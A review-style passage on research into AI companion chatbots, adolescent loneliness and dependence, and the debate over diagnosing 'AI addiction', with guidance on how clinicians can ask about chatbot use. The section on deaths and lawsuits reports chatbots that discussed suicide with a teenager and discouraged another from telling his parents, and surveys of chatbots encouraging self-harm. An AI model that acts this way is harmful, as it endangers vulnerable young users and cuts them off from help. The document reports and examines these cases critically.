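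If loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, small effects could build up over time. The sample as a whole showed no sign of this. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially in any given wave, and the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. Loneliness and chatbot use could still have risen together in a small group while others lost interest.

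Zhang and colleagues suggest that companions might do harm by taking up time that people would have spent with each other. Adults who used Character.AI more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The effects were small. Intensive use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time, and the indirect effect linking use to lower well-being through this lost time was about 0.02.

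The order of events is again uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only at the second survey. A man whose friends have moved away may talk to Character.AI because he sees fewer people, rather than the other way round. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample had also dropped out by then. The heaviest users were less likely to return and people with low well-being were more likely to, which a statistical correction can only partly fix. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes work from the same laboratory, in which the users with low well-being were those who had few people around them and turned to companions for emotional support.

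Research on Chinese college students shows how chatbots could both help and harm. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed the same students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But students who felt supported also became more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

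Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. They matched users who had taken up AI companions with similar users who had not, then compared how each group's writing changed. The results were mixed, but companion users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching cannot fully rule out other causes that arise at the same time, because someone may download a companion the same week a relationship ends.

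### Experiments

When researchers assign chatbot use at random, a breakup or a lonely childhood should be equally common in every group. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships.

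People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more. This measure combined helpful and harmful effects, and the study did not randomly assign people to see Replika as humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether participants kept using Replika or playing the word games after the study. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

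The adults in Suh and colleagues' study had earlier taken part in a five-week experiment in which one group used an AI assistant for emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day and the other carried on as usual. The first group became more attached to the assistant but not more dependent on it. A year later, the two groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

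*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, with 981 participants over four weeks. The researchers varied whether people typed or used one of two voices, and whether the conversations were personal. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, as Guingrich and Graziano point out, the trial had no group without a chatbot. It could therefore compare styles of chatting but could not establish that chatting was harmless.

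In another of Dunn's experiments, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, university students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. A chatbot such as Replika may therefore harm lonely students when it replaces time with other people, but do little harm when it replaces writing in a diary.

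Together, these experiments make it unlikely that a few weeks of light use does much harm to the average adult. They are much weaker evidence about a 15-year-old who chose her own companion and talks to it for four hours a night, because ten minutes a day is a small dose and people following a researcher's instructions may never become attached. Researchers could not ethically assign lonely teenagers to months of heavy use, so clinicians will probably have to rely on weaker study designs for the most severe cases.

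### What dependent teenagers describe

Interviews and forum posts give detail that surveys leave out. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI, in which teenagers often said they had started using it for support or creative play. Some had no one else to talk to, and others wanted somewhere to discuss their mental health without being judged. The researchers compared the posts with Griffiths' six features of addiction. They found teenagers who used the characters to control their moods, needed more and more time with them, felt distressed without them, fell out with people over them and went back after trying to quit.

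The posts also describe how teenagers stopped. Some noticed the harm for themselves, for example in their sleep or marks. Some got involved in offline life again, perhaps through a new friendship. Others quit in frustration when the platform became more restrictive. The first two ways of stopping are encouraging because they suggest that some teenagers can stop without treatment.

The posts came from 291 accounts on a forum with more than 2.5 million members. Because the researchers searched for words such as "addict", teenagers who enjoyed writing stories with a character and stopped without difficulty would not have appeared. Those who lost interest and drifted away would probably never have posted about it. The researchers also aimed to match the posts to the six features, which made addiction easier to find than grief or boredom.

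Gong and Li (2026), in *The adaptive ecological trap*, interviewed 38 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18 about generative AI of all kinds, including homework tools. From these interviews, they built a four-stage model of dependence, with stages called laying, triggering, tightening and locking the trap. In this model, dependence starts with something missing from a young person's life. A boy who has nobody to talk to after school might find that a chatbot always answers, and start going to it first. He then gets less practice at talking to classmates and becomes more awkward with them. This widens the original gap, so he needs the chatbot more than he did before.

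This model is useful because it explains how a sensible response to loneliness could become a problem. In it, distress comes first and reliance then makes it worse, which combines two of the explanations for the link between them. But the study could not have found much else, because teachers nominated pupils who showed signs of dependence and the researchers kept only those who answered yes to at least four of six questions. One question asked whether AI had ever lowered their grades or reduced their time with family and friends. A pupil who had used AI to get through a lonely term and then made friends would not have qualified.

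Gong and Li interviewed each pupil about the past and did not follow them over time, so the order of the stages depends on the pupils' memories. They acknowledge that they already believed technology overuse could be harmful, and asked outside researchers to check their categories. The model is a reasonable hypothesis for a cohort study to test. No one yet knows how many young people enter the "trap" or how many get out.

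Ha and colleagues describe a similar risk, "relational displacement", in which adolescents talk to AI instead of to other people (ASU News, *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, 2026). The researchers argue that a teenager who avoids difficult conversations with friends, relatives or partners may miss practice that helps protect against depression and loneliness. Their young participants gave examples of turning to AI instead of people, but these do not show that the teenagers later had fewer skills or worse health.

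### Relief, practice and help where care is lacking

The evidence of benefit is strongest for chatbots designed as treatment. Gong and Li cite a meta-analysis in which AI chatbots reduced depression and anxiety in adolescents and young adults by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest but worthwhile effect. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) compared a 12-week AI programme with group therapy and a waiting list in a trial with 977 university students aged 18 to 32. The AI programme reduced anxiety the most.

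Like the Woebot results, these results do not carry over to companions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, describes the evidence that companions relieve loneliness as still emerging. It reports that dependence and displacement have been documented in some groups of users, but nobody has measured how much harm companions cause across a population.

The most striking claim of benefit from companions themselves comes from the survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. As *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises it, 30 of them (3%) said that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. They said so in answer to open questions about what Replika had done for them, with no prompt about suicide, so their answers are harder to dismiss as politeness. However, suicidal thoughts often pass, and the survey had no comparison group to show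 how many would have passed without Replika. It also could not include anyone who had died.

Chatbots may also help people talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used AI to prepare for it, and the other half used AI for something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. A teenager who works out with ChatGPT how to tell her mother that she is self-harming, and then tells her, has used it well, but if she tells only ChatGPT, her mother remains unaware. The experiment does not show how often teenagers use a chatbot to prepare for such a conversation rather than to replace it.

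Support matters most where there is little other care, and Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. But even a free, purpose-built chatbot may not reach the young people waiting for help. Researchers in Japan ran a randomised trial of emol, a chatbot based on acceptance and commitment therapy, with young people on psychiatric waiting lists, but ended up publishing a termination report. A reviewer quoted in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* valued the report for what it showed about the difficulty of engaging adolescents. Teenagers will talk to a Character.AI character for hours without being asked, so a design that holds their attention may be quite different from one that treats their depression.

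### The deaths and the lawsuits

Two deaths that led to lawsuits have shaped much of the public debate. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes both. In 2024, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot that discussed suicide with him but did not encourage him to speak to his family or a professional. In 2025, a 16-year-old died by suicide after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

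Zuromski and colleagues do not mention a treating clinician in either boy's case, so their account cannot show whether one knew about the chatbots, or whether asking about them would have changed anything. Court filings can contain such details, but a complaint presents one side's allegations, and medical records may never become public. Diel and colleagues treat the allegations in these lawsuits as untested and describe such reports as "neither population-representative nor causal".

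If the records of a single case are genuine, they still prove what a chatbot said to a suicidal child, and one harmful reply is reason enough for a company to fix its product. They can also show that a teenager told a chatbot what he had told no one else. They can't show whether he would have lived without it, or how common such conversations are. About two-thirds of American teenagers use chatbots, so some of those who die by suicide will have used one even if chatbots have no effect on the risk.

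Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported this more often than older ones. These figures are high, but they depend on what each respondent counted as encouragement, and nobody checked the answers against the conversations. The survey also did not follow the adolescents to see whether any came to harm.

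Zuromski and colleagues found no prospective research on how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk or their likelihood of seeking help. Even without that research, a clinician assessing a suicidal teenager has a reason to ask about chatbots, because the teenager may already have told a chatbot about a suicide plan.

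## Cut-offs, false positives and the dispute over new diagnoses

If a school gives every pupil a questionnaire about AI, even an accurate one will flag many who have nothing wrong, because most pupils are well. This is less of a problem when a clinician asks a suicidal teenager about chatbots, because that patient is already known to be in trouble.

### What a positive result means

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 teenagers (2%) have a condition, and that a questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 teenagers with the condition and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 without it. Of the 116 teenagers above the cut-off, only 18 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is about 16%.

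The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of the group that has the condition, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table keeps sensitivity at 90% and varies the other two.

| Illustrative setting | Real cases per 1,000 | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
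|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 20 | 90% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| School | 20 | 95% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| School | 20 | 99% | 18 | 10 | 65% |
| Specialist clinic | 300 | 90% | 270 | 70 | 79% |

When a condition is rare, positive predictive value depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. If the questionnaire in the first row caught all 20 cases, its positive predictive value would rise only to 17%. Developers can increase specificity by raising the cut-off, but the questionnaire then tends to miss more real cases.

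The clinic in the last row uses the same form as the school in the first, yet nearly four in five of its positive results are correct. The Korean gaming study by Jeong and colleagues provides a real example. About one in six of its adolescents had the disorder, and 25 of the 47 who scored positive had it. In a school where 2% of pupils had the disorder, the same questionnaire would give roughly 106 positive results, of which 11 would be correct.

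A low score is also less informative than it looks. In the first row, 884 teenagers fall below the cut-off and only two of them have the condition, so a negative result is right 99.8% of the time. But assuming that every teenager was well, without using a questionnaire, would have been right 98% of the time.

### The missing figures for AI

Nobody can yet do this calculation for a scale of reliance on AI. Researchers appear not to have compared any of these scales with clinical interviews, so they cannot count how many results are right or wrong.

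The prevalence is also unknown, and counting high scorers in a survey is not enough to establish it. In the first row of the table, 11.6% of pupils score above the cut-off, nearly six times the true figure. The Chinese study that Vasiliu cites classed 17% of adolescents as dependent on AI. The true figure would be about 9% if its measure had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, or about 3% with the same sensitivity and a specificity of 85%.

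Clinical interviews are an imperfect standard too. *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder* describes a study in which two psychiatrists attended the same interview with each of 200 Chinese gamers aged 15 to 18, then diagnosed them separately. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.55 for the ICD-11 guidelines and 0.62 for the DSM-5 criteria.

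Both psychiatrists had heard the same answers, so they must have disagreed about what the answers meant. The choice of manual made less difference, since the ICD-11 and DSM-5 diagnoses agreed at 0.85. A study of AI reliance would therefore need at least two interviewers for each patient.

### Any five of nine

A cut-off also determines how much people with the same diagnosis have in common. DSM-5 asks for any five of the nine signs of internet gaming disorder. There are 126 ways to have exactly five signs, 84 ways to have six, 36 to have seven, nine to have eight and one to have all nine:

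126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

The rule allows very different teenagers to receive the same diagnosis. Two patients who each have five of the nine signs may have only one in common. In 93 of the 256 qualifying combinations, the patient doesn't have the ninth sign, the only one mainly about serious damage to daily life. However, some combinations are much more common than others.

Allowing many combinations of symptoms does not by itself discredit a diagnosis. Major depression in DSM-5 also requires five symptoms out of nine. At least one must be low mood or loss of interest, a requirement the gaming criteria lack, but that still leaves 227 combinations. ICD-11 requires every part of its definition of gaming disorder, so there is only one way to qualify.

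### The dispute over gaming disorder

In November 2016, 26 researchers wrote to the World Health Organization, asking it to remove gaming disorder from the draft of ICD-11. Aarseth, Bean and colleagues (2017) published the letter in *Scholars’ open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder proposal*. The signatories accepted that some people have serious problems with gaming but doubted that these problems amounted to a new disorder.

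One of their objections was that criteria borrowed from drug use and gambling have low specificity and so produce many false positives, because healthy players also think about games a lot, play to cheer themselves up and lie to their parents about their hours. They also pointed out that some survey respondents give extreme answers for fun, which matters a great deal when a condition is rare. In a school of 1,000 with 20 real cases, if one teenager in a hundred did this, the survey would count ten false cases as well.

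The signatories also thought that gaming might often be a way of coping with another problem. A boy who plays all night because he is depressed could then be treated for gaming but not for depression. They also predicted that a formal diagnosis would lock research into a "confirmatory approach", in which researchers would produce more questionnaires without asking whether the disorder existed.

The signatories were largely right about the questionnaires. Researchers went on to produce dozens, many based on the DSM-5 criteria, and compared few of them with any standard measure of impairment. DSM-5 lists the disorder only for further study, so even a provisional listing can have the effect that the signatories feared.

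Many clinicians and addiction researchers replied. In *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder*, Billieux, King and colleagues (2017) argued that the ICD-11 definition guards against false positives because it explicitly refers to functional impairment caused by gaming. They thought misinformation was more likely than a clear diagnostic system to cause a moral panic. In *Gaming disorder*, Saunders, Hao and colleagues argued that recognising the condition was important for treatment and prevention.

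In *A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder*, van Rooij, Ferguson and colleagues responded to ten commentaries on the critics' case. They acknowledged that most of the commentaries favoured a formal diagnosis, but still recommended caution. In *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, Rumpf, Achab and colleagues (2018) answered that these critics had overlooked the needs of patients and public health.

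The dispute was also about motives. Rumpf and colleagues warned that the gaming industry might want to deny responsibility, and that scholars in fields such as media psychology could be supplying it with arguments. The industry did oppose the diagnosis. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, quote a 2019 statement from the Entertainment Software Association that research proves games "are not addictive". But the signatories of the 2016 letter had declared that they had no industry funding, and industry support does not weaken an argument about false positives.

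The impairment requirement answers the charge that ICD-11 would turn enthusiasts into patients, but it is less helpful when another disorder may be causing the gaming, because a depressed boy who plays all night is clearly impaired. Musetti and colleagues describe an analysis of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, in which Ferguson and others concluded that problematic gaming was better understood as a consequence of other conditions, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Musetti and colleagues also report brain studies that found similarities between gaming disorder, gambling disorder and drug addiction. These similarities support the view that gaming disorder is an addiction, but they do not show which problem came first in a particular patient.

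The diagnosis is not very stable either. In another study that Musetti and colleagues review, the rate of gaming disorder hardly changed over a year, but 60.4% of the diagnosed participants had a different diagnosis by the end. The sample included many mild cases, which may come and go more than severe ones. Still, the rate in surveys can stay steady while the people diagnosed change, and a mild case recorded in a teenager's file in one school year may be out of date by the next.

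### What the experts later agreed on

By 2021 the argument had moved towards the choice of criteria. Castro-Calvo and colleagues (2021), in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, used the Delphi method with 29 international experts who had treated or studied gaming disorder. In this method, experts rate statements over several rounds to see whether they can reach an agreed level of consensus.

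They agreed that tolerance and deception were of little use for making a diagnosis or predicting how a patient would fare. They also judged that tolerance and playing to escape a bad mood could not distinguish problematic gaming from ordinary gaming. Tolerance, deception and escape are three of the nine DSM-5 signs, so a patient who has all three needs only two more to reach the threshold of five. Of the 256 possible combinations of five or more signs, 249 include at least one of these three.

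The panel rated the ICD-11 requirements highly, except for the one about losing interest in other activities, whose value they did not agree on. Musetti and colleagues suggest that such interests vary a good deal in the general population. For example, a 14-year-old who quits the violin in the year he discovers a new game might have quit anyway.

This consensus is useful guidance on what to ask, but it rests on opinion. The researchers recruited people with experience of gaming disorder, and someone who doubts that the disorder exists is less likely to have spent years treating it. The experts could also be wrong about which patients matter. *Who seeks treatment for gaming?* found that patients at gaming clinics reported relatively few symptoms and little distress, although their daily lives had suffered substantially. The researchers suggest that gaming may limit distress while displacing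 school, work and relationships. A symptom checklist could miss these patients and flag enthusiastic players who are content.

The July 2026 review *Internet Gaming Addiction in Children and Adolescents* reflects the view that much of the field now holds. It treats lasting impairment as the main test and warns that labelling common gaming behaviour as a disorder makes diagnosis less specific in young people. Both sides of the 2017 dispute would probably accept that, but they would still disagree about whether an impaired gamer has a gaming disorder.

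### Addicted to friends

According to The Psychologist, the psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg apparently coined the term "Internet Addiction Disorder" in 1995, when he posted mock diagnostic criteria for it on a bulletin board. Researchers later began to study the subject seriously.

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) made a similar joke with real data in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, the satirical study that classed 69% of its participants as addicted to their friends. They took 37 items from four published scales about Facebook and social media and replaced the technology with "spending time with friends". They gave the resulting questionnaire to 807 adults, recruited through 11 British universities, with an average age of 28.

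The new questionnaire's three groups of items had good internal consistency, and when 313 people answered it again four weeks later, their scores were similar (correlations of 0.72 to 0.86). People with high scores spent more time with friends and took more risks with their health. Developers of social media scales had cited similar findings as evidence that their scales were valid.

Satchell and colleagues then applied two cut-offs modelled on one of those scales. The lenient one classed people as addicts if they answered "neither agree nor disagree" or higher on at least 19 of the 37 items, and 558 people met it. The strict one required such answers on all 37 items, and five people (0.6%) met it. The average participant gave such answers on about 22 items, so an ordinary sociable adult would exceed the lenient cut-off.

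The same answers therefore made the illness look epidemic or rare depending on the cut-off, and none of the usual checks revealed that it was invented. An AI scale whose developers have checked it only against other questionnaires could mislead in the same way.

The study does not prove that problems with social media or AI are imaginary. Eleven of its 37 items, including "My friends know a lot about me", came from a Facebook scale that was not designed to measure addiction. People also tended to disagree with the items about real damage. The average answer was 3.88 out of 5 for friends knowing a lot about them, but only 1.97 for time with friends having harmed their job or studies. A scale made up only of items about damage would have found far fewer "addicts". The joke is therefore most effective as a criticism of scales that mix enthusiasm with harm, which was also the main criticism in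 the 2026 re-analysis of the Social Media Disorder Scale.

### The case for an AI addiction diagnosis

Researchers have proposed a disorder of AI use under several names. In *Addressing the Mental Health Implications of ChatGPT Dependency*, Garcia (2024) discussed, as a speculative concern, a "ChatGPT-Dependency Disorder" in which people depend excessively on ChatGPT for company, decisions and emotional support. Other researchers write about generative AI addiction. According to Vasiliu, an article by Zhou and Zhang was the first to mention addiction to generative AI chatbots.

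The argument for a generative AI addiction syndrome, under any of these names, starts with how chatbots reward their users. A chatbot replies at once and usually agrees, and because its wording is unpredictable, the next reply might be better than the last. Some companion apps also send notifications that prompt the user to return. On this view, these rewards can turn a habit into a compulsion that the person can no longer control and continues despite the harm. One review that Vasiliu discusses links these features to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, but only as a hypothesis.

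Vasiliu also explains why a chatbot might need its own category. Games reward achievement, and social media offers uncertain approval from many people. A chatbot gives an immediate, personal answer every time, and people tend to attribute empathy to it. If these differences lead to a distinct pattern of harm, the gaming criteria will not describe it well.

When Replika removed its erotic roleplay, users on Reddit described grief, anger and loss, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. The comparison is open to doubt, because people also grieve when a close friend moves abroad, and few psychiatrists would call that withdrawal. To tell grief from withdrawal, researchers would need to know whether the distress drives people back to compulsive use.

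Vasiliu also describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the five with two non-romantic characters who behaved like caring sisters. He improved over the next ten days. One adult's case cannot establish a syndrome, but this man was clearly impaired, and his psychiatrist could help him without an official name for the problem.

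In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating intense relationships with chatbots within a behavioural addiction framework. They are particularly concerned that such a relationship might, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms in a vulnerable person. Their paper is a viewpoint based on emerging clinical observations and offers a hypothesis to test. The idea has still reached mainstream psychiatry. Psychiatric Times' *Assessing and Treating Digital Behavioral Addictions* (2026) describes a presentation at that year's American Psychiatric Association meeting that covered AI alongside gaming and online gambling.

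### The case against

In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that "ChatGPT addiction" is not an established condition. They found at least four scales for it, all built on the criteria for drug addiction. In their view, researchers should call a behaviour addictive only when there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment, and chatbot studies had not provided it. They warn of needless treatment and of excessive regulation of useful tools.

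Joël Billieux, the third author, had defended gaming disorder in 2017. His rejection of the chatbot diagnosis is consistent with that defence, because he supported the gaming diagnosis for requiring impairment and nobody had shown enough impairment from chatbot use. Someone who accepts gaming disorder can therefore reject AI addiction for now and change their mind if the evidence improves.

That paper appeared in March 2025, and more research has been published since. Teenagers have described losing sleep and failing to quit, but studies that followed people over time have found little sign of serious harm to the average user. So the objection still holds for a new diagnosis, though it is less persuasive as a reason to doubt that any individual has lost control. It also applies most clearly to using ChatGPT for work and study, which is quite different from a 15-year-old talking to a roleplay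 partner until three every morning.

Another difficulty is that the term "AI addiction" is so broad. Montag, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically*, point out that AI is a general-purpose technology found in phone assistants, social media feeds and robots, and they critically discuss the term "ChatGPT addiction". Like a single score for AI dependence, a diagnosis of "AI addiction" could group together a student who cannot write without help and a widower in love with a chatbot.

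Some researchers already write about AI dependency as an established addiction. Dagnino and colleagues quote a 2025 paper's claim that it "is now being recognized as a specific form of behavioral addiction", but neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 recognises it. Another 2025 paper in the same review distinguishes dependence from addiction and describes dependence as generally less severe. Treating the question as settled is close to what Aarseth and colleagues feared for gaming, except that AI dependency does not have even a provisional listing.

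### Heavy use as compensation

A third view is that people use chatbots heavily to make up for something missing, such as company or a way to calm down. The idea comes from a 2014 critique of internet addiction research by Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, who also co-wrote the letter about gaming. Vasiliu applies the idea to chatbots, suggesting that problematic use may be a poor way of coping with distress rather than an addiction in its own right.

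Several findings fit this view. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high-school students in which those who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than non-users. That comparison cannot show whether the loneliness came first. Distress did tend to come first in the Chinese study by Huang and colleagues, though that study involved an older kind of AI.

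The compensation view and the addiction view lead to different predictions about recovery. Suppose a girl starts confiding in a chatbot after moving to a new school, and a year later she has close friends. If she was compensating for loneliness, her use should fall without anyone restricting it. If she is addicted, she should keep staying up with the chatbot and regretting it. Researchers could test this by following lonely teenagers as their circumstances change, though no one appears to have done so.

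Both views can also be true of the same person. Many people with alcohol problems began drinking to relieve anxiety, and some go on drinking after the anxiety has gone. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, similarly argue against looking for a single cause, because mental illness arises from a complex mix of genes and environment. The compensation view is still a useful starting point for clinicians because it directs their attention to loneliness or depression that may need treatment whether or not an addiction has developed.

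### Frances's middle position

Allen Frances led the work on DSM-IV, the previous edition of the American manual, and later became a prominent critic of diagnostic inflation, the spread of diagnoses to people whose behaviour or distress is within the normal range. He set out his view on this debate in *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, September 2025).

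Frances argues that it is "far too early" to add chatbot addiction, or chatbot-induced psychosis, mania or eating disorder, to the diagnostic manuals, because when he wrote, chatbots had been widely available for only three years and there were very few systematic studies of their psychiatric effects. He nonetheless compares companies that offer chatbots free to a drug pusher giving out samples in a schoolyard, and writes that dependence on them is "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". He advises against chatbot therapy or companionship for anyone under 18.

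The same shortage of studies undermines his claim that dependence is probably lifelong. Nobody could have observed a lifelong course in three years, and some teenagers on the Character.AI forum described stopping on their own. His advice on diagnosis is sounder than his comparison with drugs and does not depend on it.

Frances does want clinicians to consider chatbots when a patient develops new symptoms or existing ones get worse. He would make this part of standard differential diagnosis, in which a doctor works through the possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. For example, a psychiatrist seeing a 16-year-old girl who has stopped eating lunch would consider depression, an eating disorder, bullying and physical illness, and would also find out whether a chatbot had been praising the girl's weight loss. If the girl met the criteria for anorexia, that would be her diagnosis, and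 the chatbot would be one of the things making it worse.

Like the British advice on social media, this approach needs much less evidence than recognising a new disorder does, because the patient is already unwell. But a new technology can distract clinicians from more ordinary explanations. A psychiatrist who finds 200 pages of chatbot conversation may pay too little attention to what is happening at home.

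### The costs of a label and the costs of having none

A diagnosis of AI addiction would do most harm to people who did not have the condition. If the school in the first row of the table sent all 116 high scorers for a one-hour assessment, 98 of the 116 hours would go to teenagers without the condition, while others waited. Some of the 98 might then receive treatment they did not need. A depressed teenager among them might fare worse, because a clinician who had already attributed her tiredness and isolation to AI addiction could stop looking for another cause.

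Stigma is harder to measure. Aarseth and colleagues expected a gaming diagnosis to increase conflict between parents and children, and pointed to reports of physical and psychological abuse at military-style "gaming-addiction camps". Those camps existed before ICD-11 recognised the disorder, so their operators did not need an official diagnosis to justify them. Recognition might make the camps look more legitimate, or it might give health authorities a standard of care to challenge them with.

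Having no diagnosis for a problem also has drawbacks. Rumpf and colleagues argued that a gaming diagnosis would make treatment and prevention easier for people who needed them. Where insurers require a diagnostic code before they pay, a clinician may be unable to bill for a problem without one. Many heavy users of AI companions would qualify for a diagnosis of depression or anxiety. But a boy like the patients at the gaming clinics, who has stopped going to school but is not very distressed, may not meet the criteria for any other diagnosis, even though he still needs help.

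At present, though, a diagnostic code would mostly lead insurers to pay for untested care. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use, only methods borrowed from work on social media and internet addiction. Reimbursement wouldn't do much good until treatments had been through trials, and trials need agreed criteria for choosing patients. As the American Psychiatric Association did for gaming, researchers can agree on such criteria without making them a diagnosis.

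The argument about research funding is also weaker than it looks. Dagnino and colleagues found three studies of problematic AI use from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from roughly the first seven months of 2025, even though no official disorder existed. But most were surveys, which cost far less than a study with clinical interviews and a year of follow-up. Funders may hesitate to pay for that kind of study when no manual recognises the condition.

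For now, introducing a new diagnosis looks more harmful than waiting. Clinicians can already treat accompanying depression or sleep problems and record chatbot use in the notes without calling it a disease. The balance would change if researchers showed that a group of young people stayed impaired by their use of AI after treatment for everything else, because existing diagnoses would then not adequately describe their problem.

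## How to ask about AI companions in an interview

A clinician can take a patient's chatbot use into account only if somebody mentions it, and young patients rarely do. The best American figures come from a RAND-led online survey by McBain and colleagues. In November 2025 they invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 from a national panel, and 1,009 took part. Of the respondents, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health. Among these users, 63.3% had told nobody, 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

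Young people who had discussed their mental health with a physician in the past six months were more likely than other respondents to have asked a chatbot for advice. In this group, 27.7% had done so, and their odds were 1.89 times those of other respondents after McBain and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and sex (plausible range 1.18 to 3.03). Chatbot users who had seen a doctor were no more likely than other users to have told anyone about their chatbot use, but there were only 54 of them, so the survey could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

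As Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Parallel Consultation*, nobody asked respondents specifically about telling a doctor. The share who had not told one must be higher than 63.3%, because some of the 16.4% had told only a parent or teacher. At most about one user in six had told a doctor, though many had not seen one about their mental health and so had little occasion to. Users who had not told a doctor were not necessarily keeping it secret. More than half of users asked for this kind of advice less than once a month, and a girl who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam may not have thought it worth mentioning.

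In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 applied psychology students in Belgium who had used chatbots in this way. Forty-two were in therapy or had been in the past, and 35 of them (83%) had not told their therapist about it. The students were aged 18 to 27, mostly women, and took part for course credit, so they don't represent 14-year-olds well. Half of the 42 had finished therapy, and some of them may have done so before they first confided in a chatbot.

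The same researchers surveyed 276 adults from the general public, whose average age was 45. Among those in treatment at the time, 64% had not told their therapist, compared with 88% of those whose treatment had ended. The 64% figure is probably the better guide to current patients.

Some of the students' reasons for using chatbots suggest why they might not volunteer that they use them. Nearly half found a chatbot easier to talk to than a real person, and a third valued the anonymity. Clinicians may also be failing to ask. *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents who injure themselves, notes that clinicians routinely ask about other treatment but seldom include apps, websites or other digital tools.

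### What clinicians have proposed

In *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Saba and Weeks (2026) argue that mental health professionals should ask about AI as they already ask about sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol, according to Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?*. Shaddy Saba, who teaches social work at New York University, suggests that the therapist first say that many people now use ChatGPT and similar tools for emotional support, and then ask: "Is that the case for you? Have you tried that?" The therapist would then ask what the patient found helpful, followed by what was unhelpful or caused problems, and offer to explain risks such as the loss of privacy.

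Asking about chatbots is more like asking about sleep than asking about alcohol. A doctor who asks a teenager about drinking can follow up with short, validated tests and knows roughly how much alcohol is dangerous. But Kahlon and colleagues found no validated screening questions for AI use, and no one has established a harmful number of hours. A question about chatbots, like one about sleep, is mainly a way to learn about the rest of a patient's life. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told NPR that people often tell chatbots what they fear others would judge them for. The NPR story gives suicidal thoughts as an example of what a patient may hide from a therapist.

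*Tips for Clinicians to Help Manage Adolescent Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use* (Kelly, Logan and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to assess adolescents' chatbot use routinely and keep monitoring it. The tip sheet, by two psychologists and a child psychiatrist at UMass Chan Medical School and a fourth colleague, recommends discussing benefits as well as risks without judgement and explaining how a chatbot differs from a proven treatment.

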